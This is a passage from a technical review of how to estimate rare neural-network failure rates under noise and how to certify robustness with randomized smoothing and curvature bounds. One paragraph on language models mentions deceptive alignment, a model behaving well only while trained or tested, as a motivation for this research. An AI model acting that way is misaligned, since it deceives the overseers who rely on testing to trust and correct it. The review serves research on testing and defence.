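Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a ReLU network, whole-number variables can represent whether each unit is on or off, and everything else is linear. Bai and colleagues give the constraints for fully connected, convolutional, pooling and normalisation layers, and for random forests. The first search is useful on its own because it gives the exact Euclidean distance ‖r*‖ when it finishes.

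The sampler then draws from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point. If it chooses the point a with probability α, no error in the half-space of a can have a weight above

exp(−‖a‖²/2) / α

Since the half-spaces cover the whole error set, the sampler can't produce the enormous weights of the previous example. With both design points in the mixture, about 540 samples would be enough to estimate that error rate of two in a million.

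Bai and colleagues prove that the estimator is asymptotically optimal for piecewise linear models and Gaussian inputs. This means that, as the failure becomes rarer, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially, while for plain sampling it grows exponentially. The guarantee applies in the limit and doesn't bound the error of any particular estimate. They demonstrate the method on a classification model from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets.

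The searches are computationally demanding because each is at least as hard as verifying the network, and a network with many folds in its boundary can have a very large number of dominating points. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes an attempt on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two layers of 20 ReLU units, which was about 95% accurate on test images. Even this tiny network had a "huge" number of dominating points, so the study compares estimators that use different numbers of them.

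It can be reasonable to ignore some boundaries. Suppose again that one boundary lies at 4.75σ, but that the second, in a perpendicular direction, is now 6.5σ away. The second contributes only 0.004% of the errors, so an estimate that ignores it is almost exactly right. But rare samples with enormous weights still dominate the variance, so an efficiency criterion based on variance would require about 2 × 10¹³ samples for 10% accuracy. That criterion is too strict here, because nearly every run of a few hundred samples would give a good answer.

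It is hard to know when to stop listing boundaries. About 25,000 boundaries at 6.5σ, each negligible by itself, would contribute as many errors as the one at 4.75σ, and we can't tell from an incomplete list how many remain.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that doesn't need a design point. It writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. In terms of the score difference f, which is positive when the label is correct, the method works as follows:

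1. Draw N noisy copies of x0 and compute f for each.
2. Keep the tenth of the copies with the lowest values of f. The highest value among them becomes the new level, and the estimate is multiplied by 0.1.
3. Replace the discarded copies with duplicates of the survivors.
4. Move every copy with a series of random steps, rejecting steps that would take it above the level. The acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like ordinary noise restricted to that region.
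5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply by the share of copies that are errors.

An error rate of one in a million is the product of six factors of 0.1. The errors in these factors accumulate, so 10% accuracy would require about 5,400 copies even if the random steps made them fully independent. With 20 steps per copy at each level, the total is about half a million evaluations of the network. That is about 180 times fewer than plain sampling requires, and about 1,000 times more than sampling around the design point requires when the boundary is flat.

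Splitting also produces a collection of errors that resemble the ones noise would cause, far from x0, instead of a single unusually close one. If several stretches of boundary matter, different copies can reach different ones. If the true probability is zero, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the run and return zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. They present the method as an alternative to formal verification when a proof takes too much computation or when a small risk is acceptable. Finding an error proves that the network can fail, but a run that finds none provides only statistical evidence.

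Often the analyst only needs to know whether the failure probability is below some critical level. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turn splitting into a hypothesis test for this. Their guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, and they report that the test needs few calls to the network even for large models.

### Adding gradients to splitting

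Splitting's random steps are its weakness because, in thousands of dimensions, few random directions lead towards an error. The copies may therefore stay close to their ancestors and miss most of the error set. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* describes a method that uses the network's gradients to guide the steps.

Gradients can't guide a copy through a region with a hard edge, so the method replaces the levels with a smooth penalty. It multiplies the noise density by exp(−λ·max(f, 0)) and gradually raises λ. The resulting density is ordinary noise at λ = 0 and concentrates on errors as λ grows. Each increase in λ contributes one factor to the estimate. Between increases, the copies move by Langevin steps, which combine a gradient step with random noise, or by Hamiltonian steps, which follow the gradient for longer.

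The study first tested the method on a linear model with a known failure probability, with 200 runs per setting. When that probability was one in a million, the gradient-guided versions were more accurate than those without gradients if computation was limited, but the difference disappeared with more computation. When it was one in 10¹², the gradient-guided versions were clearly more accurate at every amount of computation tested.

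The tests on trained networks used uniform noise, which adds an independent amount between −ε and ε to each input value. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 200 units. The study tested each ImageNet network on one image.

| Network | ε | Reference failure probability | Splitting without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | far too low with few steps |
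| MNIST, fully connected | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | too low with few steps |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | too low, and zero in one setting |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | zero, even with many copies and steps |

On the harder MNIST problem, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 steps per level to reach the reference value, while the Hamiltonian version needed about 10 and its estimates varied much less between runs. The simpler Langevin version was slightly more efficient than the Hamiltonian one. These comparisons count each gradient as two calls to the network.

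The MNIST reference values come from very long runs of the gradient-guided method, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. But the other methods approached the same values when they had enough steps, which is better evidence that the values are right. The two ImageNet results show that rare-event estimation is possible at a size that Tit and Furon's importance sampling can't handle, though two images are a small sample. The gradient-guided method requires a setting that was tuned separately for each network in the study, and its guarantees apply only as the number of copies grows without limit.

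The two MNIST values also test the flat-boundary formula. A failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to β = 8.1. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.18 makes the noise 20% stronger, so with a flat boundary β should fall to 6.75 and the failure probability should rise to about 7 × 10⁻¹². The reference value is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, about 23,000 times higher. The boundary around this image may bend towards it, or stronger noise may bring many additional stretches of boundary within reach. An analyst who had measured the failure probability at one noise level and extrapolated to the other would have been badly wrong. (The formula treats the combined effect of the uniform noise as normally distributed, which is less accurate so far out in the tail, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.)

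Splitting and importance sampling are both unbiased, but a typical run of either underestimates the failure probability, because rare, very high estimates pull up the average. A zero from splitting, or a low figure from importance sampling with a small apparent error, is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the result stays the same with more steps, more samples or different starting points. The result is more credible when the two methods agree, because only importance sampling relies on the attack's design point.

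### Language models

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies the same estimation problem for language models. Their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, such as words or parts of words, so there is no Gaussian noise to shift and no design point at a Euclidean distance. Importance sampling instead favours inputs that make the target output more likely, then weights the samples to correct for this. The paper compares it with activation extrapolation, which tries to estimate the probability of a rare output from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. ARC is interested in behaviour too rare to appear in testing, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is being trained or tested.

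## What does accuracy under Gaussian noise guarantee about worst-case perturbations?

A low noise error rate p guarantees almost nothing about the distance from the clean input x0 to the network's nearest error, because a tiny region of errors right next to x0 would barely change p. A low p does guarantee a minimum distance from x0 to the nearest error of a different classifier, built by randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the network's labels for many noisy copies of the input.

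The smoothed classifier returns the label that the inner network is most likely to give to an input x plus Gaussian noise of level σ. The inner network's error rate under this noise is p(x), so p(x0) = p. With two classes, the smoothed classifier is correct wherever p(x) is below one half. An attacker therefore has to move the input to a point where the inner network misclassifies at least half of the noisy copies, and a tiny error region can't cause that many errors.

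Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved it with tools from information theory. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the error rate alone.

### The certified radius

For two classes and p below one half, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within a distance of

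R = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x0. This certified radius is the first-order formula run backwards, so it equals the distance to a flat boundary with the same error rate.

The proof looks for the worst possible error set. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x0 to x0 + δ. We know that the error set has probability p under noise around x0, and we want the highest probability it could have under noise around x0 + δ. At a point x, the ratio of the second noise density to the first is

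exp(δ·(x − x0)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

The ratio depends only on how far x lies in the direction of δ. Let H be the half-space beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, placed so that H has probability p around x0. Every point in H has a higher ratio than every point outside it.

If another error set E also has probability p around x0, then the part of H outside E and the part of E outside H are equally probable around x0. The ratio is higher throughout the first part, so that part is more probable around x0 + δ. Therefore, no error set with probability p around x0 is more probable around x0 + δ than H. This argument proves the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

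The plane bounding H lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(p) from x0. Moving the input by δ brings it closer by ‖δ‖, so

p(x0 + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

The right-hand side stays below one half when ‖δ‖ < −σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the result. With p = 1% and σ = 0.1, R is 0.233. A change of length 0.1 can raise the error rate to at most 9%, and a change of length 0.2 can raise it to at most 37%.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or the shape of its boundary. Cohen and colleagues also show that the result can't be improved without more information, because for any change longer than R, some inner classifier has the same error rate at x0 and makes the smoothed classifier change its label. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, R is also an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the inner network's nearest error.

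With more than two classes, let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The radius becomes

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If 30% of the noisy copies are misclassified, R is 0.52σ when they all get the same wrong label and 0.90σ when they are split equally among three wrong labels. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which treats all errors as one class. This gives a valid radius that may be smaller than necessary.

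### The network inside can still be wrong

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) make the same distinction in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, where they note that such certificates were available for smoothed networks but not for large neural networks on their own.

If the inner network's boundary is flat, the distinction makes no difference. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its labels unchanged and that R equals the true distance to the boundary, ‖r*‖. With a curved boundary, the two distances differ. When the curvature is small and spread over many directions, the shifted estimate from the section on curvature gives p ≈ Φ(−(‖r*‖/σ + ½σΣκi)). Substituting this into the formula for R gives

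R ≈ ‖r*‖ + ½σ²Σκi

In the CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.1 and ‖r*‖ = 0.233, if ‖r*‖κi is 0.001 in all 3,071 tangent directions, R is about 0.30. The certified ball then contains an input that the inner network misclassifies, but the smoothed classifier still labels that input correctly. Because the boundary bends away from this input on all sides, noise has to move a copy of it another 0.066 on average to cause an error, and the inner network misclassifies only about 25% of the noisy copies.

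If ‖r*‖κi is −0.001 instead, R is about 0.17, and the smoothed classifier is less robust than the network inside it because smoothing has moved the boundary towards x0. The inner network still correctly classifies every point at a distance of 0.2 from x0, but it misclassifies more than half of the noisy copies of the point in the direction of r*.

Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest that R is often close to ‖r*‖ for networks trained on noisy images. For their adversarially trained network, smoothing would tend to certify a radius smaller than the distance from an image to the nearest error of the unsmoothed network.

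### Smoothing shrinks compact regions

When a class occupies a bounded region, its boundary curves around the inputs inside, and smoothing moves that boundary inwards. The earlier classifier, which is correct everywhere within 5.71 of x0 and wrong beyond, has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. A noisy copy of an input at distance a from x0 typically lies √(a² + dσ²) from x0. This equals 5.71 when a is about 1.4, so the smoothed classifier is correct only within about 1.4 of x0. The certified radius is only 0.233, because a flat boundary at that distance would give the same error rate.

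In this example, the region vanishes once σ exceeds about 5.71/√d, or 0.103. The smoothed classifier then mislabels x0, even though the inner network makes no errors within a distance of 5.71 of x0.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove general results of this kind in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. If there are c classes and a class region fits inside a ball of radius ρ, the region shrinks when σ exceeds ρ√c/√(2(d − 1)) and vanishes when σ exceeds ρ√c/√d. Regions that extend to infinity inside a narrow enough cone also shrink in the direction the cone limits them. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space is narrow enough.

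All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie within √d/2 of the uniform grey image. By the theorem, if a class region lies inside that ball, no input in it can have a certificate once σ reaches 0.71, whatever the dimension. Some classes of a trained network don't meet this condition. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues still certified a radius of 3 for 12% of ImageNet images, so the regions of those images' classes must extend well beyond the range of legal pixel values.

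The shrinking affects some classes more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise, smoothed them at the same σ, and measured accuracy for each class. In the third column of the table, misclassified images count as having a radius of zero.

| σ | Accuracy, worst and best class | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correctly classified images |
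|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% and 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% and 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% and 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% and 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5% and 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% and 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The radius for correctly classified images keeps growing with σ, but the average over all images peaks at a σ between 0.5 and 1, because the classifier misclassifies more images as σ increases. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier recognised about 22% of cats and 68% of ships. A single certified accuracy for the whole test set doesn't show this difference between classes.

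For networks trained without noise, the effect was far stronger. At σ = 0.5, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero, while one had 98%. Part of this drop may be due to the lack of noisy training images rather than the geometry of class regions. Training with noise enlarges compact regions, but this only partly offsets the shrinking. Using 10 noisy copies of each training image at a time, instead of one, raised the worst class's accuracy at σ = 1 from 22% to only 28%. With 25 copies it was 27%, and with 50 it was 3%.

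### Certifying from a sample

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a certificate relies on an upper confidence limit for it. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x0 and note the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many receive a different label.
3. Calculate an upper limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is below one half, return the label and the radius R that the limit implies. Otherwise, abstain.

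Step 2 uses separate copies because reusing the first 100 would bias the count in favour of the chosen label. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

At moderate error rates, sampling costs little. If 1% of the 100,000 copies are errors, the upper limit is about 1.1%, and R falls only from 2.33σ to 2.29σ. At very low error rates, the sample size becomes the main constraint. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the data are still consistent with an error rate of up to 1 − 0.001^(1/n), so

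R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

Even a perfect classifier can't be certified beyond a radius of 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies, 4.35σ with a million, or 4.83σ with ten million.

The rare-event methods of the previous section can estimate much smaller error rates, but a certificate needs a guaranteed upper limit on p. These methods usually underestimate p, which would make R too large. Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' splitting method because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee that holds with high probability.

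An attacker can also exploit the sampling. Near the edge of the certified ball, the correct label may win only slightly more than half of the votes. The smoothed classifier's exact prediction is unchanged there, but a program that estimates it from a few noisy copies will often abstain. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, it abstains in a two-class problem unless at least 67 copies agree. If the boundary is flat, abstentions become common about 0.44σ before the edge. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority keeps a safe margin.

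### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with added noise and ran the certification procedure on 500 test images. In 2019, they reported that no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet. The table gives their published results and the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies of an image at each noise level.

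| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius tested | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 3 | 12% | 44% |

The third row can't be right as published, because its radius is above the limit for σ = 0.5. The 19% at radius 2 probably comes from the network with σ = 1.

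At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on ImageNet has length 97, which is 194 times a radius of 0.5. To certify that radius for an image, the network must mislabel fewer than about 2.3% of copies with this noise added. A larger σ makes larger radii possible but obscures more of the image, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a classifier can have a larger radius on larger images because they tolerate more noise, even though the formula for R doesn't contain d. If a picture has 224 × 224 pixels instead of 56 × 56, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise level by a factor of four, so a classifier can withstand four times the σ and have four times the radius. Enlarging an adversarial change along with the picture also makes it four times as long, so the classifier needs the larger radius to protect against the same visible change as before.

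Certification was slow, taking 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the ImageNet images.

Because the theorem holds for any inner classifier, progress since then has depended largely on making networks more accurate under noise. Kaur and colleagues list two methods that by late 2019 had beaten plain training on noisy images. Stability training improved certified accuracy substantially, and the other method runs adversarial training on the smoothed network itself.

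Later methods avoid training a network from scratch. Denoised smoothing places a second network in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise. The two together count as the inner classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) instead adapts a pretrained vision transformer to noisy images by training a small number of added parameters. It reports certified accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and over 61% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is comparable to the result with a diffusion model as the denoiser. The abstract doesn't give a radius for these figures, and certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the 61% can't be compared directly with the 49% at radius 0.5 from 2019.

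A certificate guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same within the certified radius, however large that radius is. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, warn that a model can be highly robust and consistently wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set accounts for this by counting only correct predictions, but a certificate for a new image gives no evidence that the predicted label is right.

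### Adding the gradient

The error rate p measures how often noise causes errors, but not where the errors lie. If they lie on opposite sides of x0, moving towards some of them means moving away from others, so the true radius should be larger than R.

The gradient of p(x) at x0 contains some of this information. It is longest when all the errors lie behind one flat boundary, where its length is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, with φ the standard normal density. A shorter gradient rules out that worst case. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the worst case is then a slab, with correct inputs between two parallel planes and errors on both sides. Let the planes lie at distances aσ and bσ from x0, with a the smaller. They must satisfy

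Φ(a) − Φ(−b) = 1 − p and φ(a) − φ(b) = σ‖∇p‖

The certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(a − r) − Φ(−b − r) = ½

The gain is greatest when the gradient is zero and x0 lies midway between the planes. The table compares the two radii in that case.

| Error rate p | R from p alone | R with a zero gradient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 168% |
| 10% | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 28% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 11% |
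| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 3.29σ | 6% |

For small error rates, the gain is close to that from halving p, because half of the errors lie on each side. In the example where the classifier is correct only within 5.71 of x0, the errors surround x0 evenly and the gradient is zero. The smoothed classifier's true radius is about 1.4, but the second-order certificate rises only from 0.233 to 0.258, because the gradient would also be zero if the errors lay on just two opposite sides.

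In the example with slight curvature in 3,071 directions, the gradient of p would not help. The curvature averages out, so p and its gradient are almost exactly what they would be for a flat boundary at distance 0.30.

Levine and colleagues prove that no certificate based only on the error rate and the length of its gradient can guarantee a larger radius than theirs, and they call the small gain a fundamental negative result. The gain is even smaller in practice because they must also estimate the gradient from noisy samples. Their estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the input dimension d. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, they saw no significant increase in the radius until they used 10 million samples per image.

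The same paper also proposes dipole smoothing, which takes less computation to detect errors on opposite sides of the input. For each noise vector ε, it tests both x0 + ε and x0 − ε. If both are errors, no perturbation can move the input closer to both. The number of samples needed doesn't depend explicitly on the dimension d, so the method works on full-size images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it gave modest improvements, mainly with a million samples and for images with small certified radii. For images with large radii, the extra estimation error could reduce the certified radius, typically by less than 1%.

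### Perturbations measured in other ways

Mohapatra and colleagues independently derived the same second-order certificate and also found only marginal gains in Euclidean distance. They found larger gains for other kinds of perturbation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the errors lie.

Without the gradient, the boundary could lie in any direction, so the guaranteed region is a ball. Knowing the gradient extends this region in directions away from the errors. If the gradient has its greatest possible length, the error set must be a half-space, and every point outside it is safe. Suppose that the boundary in the CIFAR-10 example is flat, at distance 0.233, and that all 3,072 pixel values carry equal weight. A single pixel value would then have to change by about 13 to cause an error. Since pixel values range from 0 to 1, no change to a single value can cause an error, whereas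 the ball guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.233.

Using 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues report significantly larger certificates for changes measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute pixel changes) and for changes confined to the red channel. Smoothing with uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 certificates than their method but performs poorly for Euclidean distance.

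The hardest case is the ℓ∞ norm, which allows a small change to every pixel at once. A Euclidean radius R guarantees only that the prediction stays the same when each of the d pixel values changes by at most R/√d. On ImageNet, changing every value by one brightness level has a Euclidean length of 1.52, so a radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of a level. Several research groups proved in 2020 that certificates based on the error rate alone can't do much better than this factor of 1/√d while keeping high accuracy.

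Mohapatra and colleagues respond that these impossibility results do not apply to certificates that use derivatives. A function smoothed with Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all the derivatives at x0 together determine the smoothed classifier's scores at every input. In principle, a certificate that uses enough of these derivatives could come arbitrarily close to the true safe region, except for inputs where no label gets more than half the votes.

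In practice, the number of samples required severely limits this approach. Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion samples for one CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for one ImageNet image. Estimating only its Euclidean length takes fewer, since the number of samples grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. But the ℓ∞ certificate also requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and the number of samples for that grows with d. With 4 million samples per image, the ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly. Using more derivatives brings the certificate closer to the smoothed classifier's true radius but doesn't make the classifier itself more robust.

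### Certificates from a curvature bound

Curvature can also certify an ordinary network directly, without noise or voting. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate a lower limit m and an upper limit M on the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the score difference f that hold at every possible input. They then minimise

½‖x − x0‖² + ηf(x)

over all inputs x, for a fixed number η. At the nearest boundary point f is zero, so the expression equals ½‖r*‖² there. Its minimum over all x can't be larger than that, which gives a lower bound on ‖r*‖.

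The bound is useful only if we can be sure of finding the true minimum. The Hessian of the expression is I + ηH, where I is the identity matrix. If η lies between −1/M and −1/m, with m negative and M positive, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues anywhere, so the expression is convex and a standard search can't get stuck in a local minimum. The method tries different values of η in this range and keeps the largest lower bound.

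If the minimum happens to fall on the decision boundary, the bound is exact and the method has found the design point, with a proof that no error is closer. At that point, η equals ‖r*‖/‖∇f‖, so the upper limit on η becomes

‖r*‖ · m/‖∇f‖ ≥ −1

Breitung's formula uses almost the same condition on each ‖r*‖κi at the design point. Here the condition must hold for the most negative curvature that f could have anywhere, which is much stricter.

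Singla and Feizi therefore add a penalty on the curvature bound during training. The table gives their results on MNIST for networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per hidden layer. It shows how often the method found a provably nearest error for one wrong class.

| Layers | Provably nearest, normal training | Provably nearest, curvature penalty | Accuracy, normal and penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.8% and 98.3% |
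| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.5% and 97.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.2% and 95.2% |

The curvature bound multiplies the limits for each layer, so it quickly becomes loose as networks get deeper. After normal training, its average certificate was 0.485 for two layers but only 0.005 for four. CROWN, an earlier method based on limits on each network's slope, gave 0.284 and 0.195. With a small curvature penalty, the curvature bound's averages rose to 0.85 and 1.05, well above CROWN's.

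Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave a certified accuracy of 69.8% at radius 1.58 for networks with two layers, 57.8% for three and 53.2% for four. The best results from two earlier certified training methods were about 45% at every depth. Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi calculate the certificate only for the class with the second-highest score. This certificate doesn't rule out a closer error with a different label, and the tests of attacks on ImageNet networks showed that such errors can occur.

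They also report higher robust accuracy than randomized smoothing for networks with two and three layers, but note that the comparison isn't direct because their certificates are certain, while those from smoothing hold with high probability. The curvature method requires smooth activation functions, except in a variant for two-layer ReLU networks. They left CIFAR-10 out of their comparison with earlier training methods because shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

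Smoothing avoids these restrictions because the noise limits the curvature, as Singla and Feizi also prove. If the inner network returns only labels, the second derivative of p(x) in any direction can't exceed 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.48/σ². This limit doesn't depend on the network's depth or activation functions, so smoothing can certify a deep ReLU network even when the network's own boundary has many folds.
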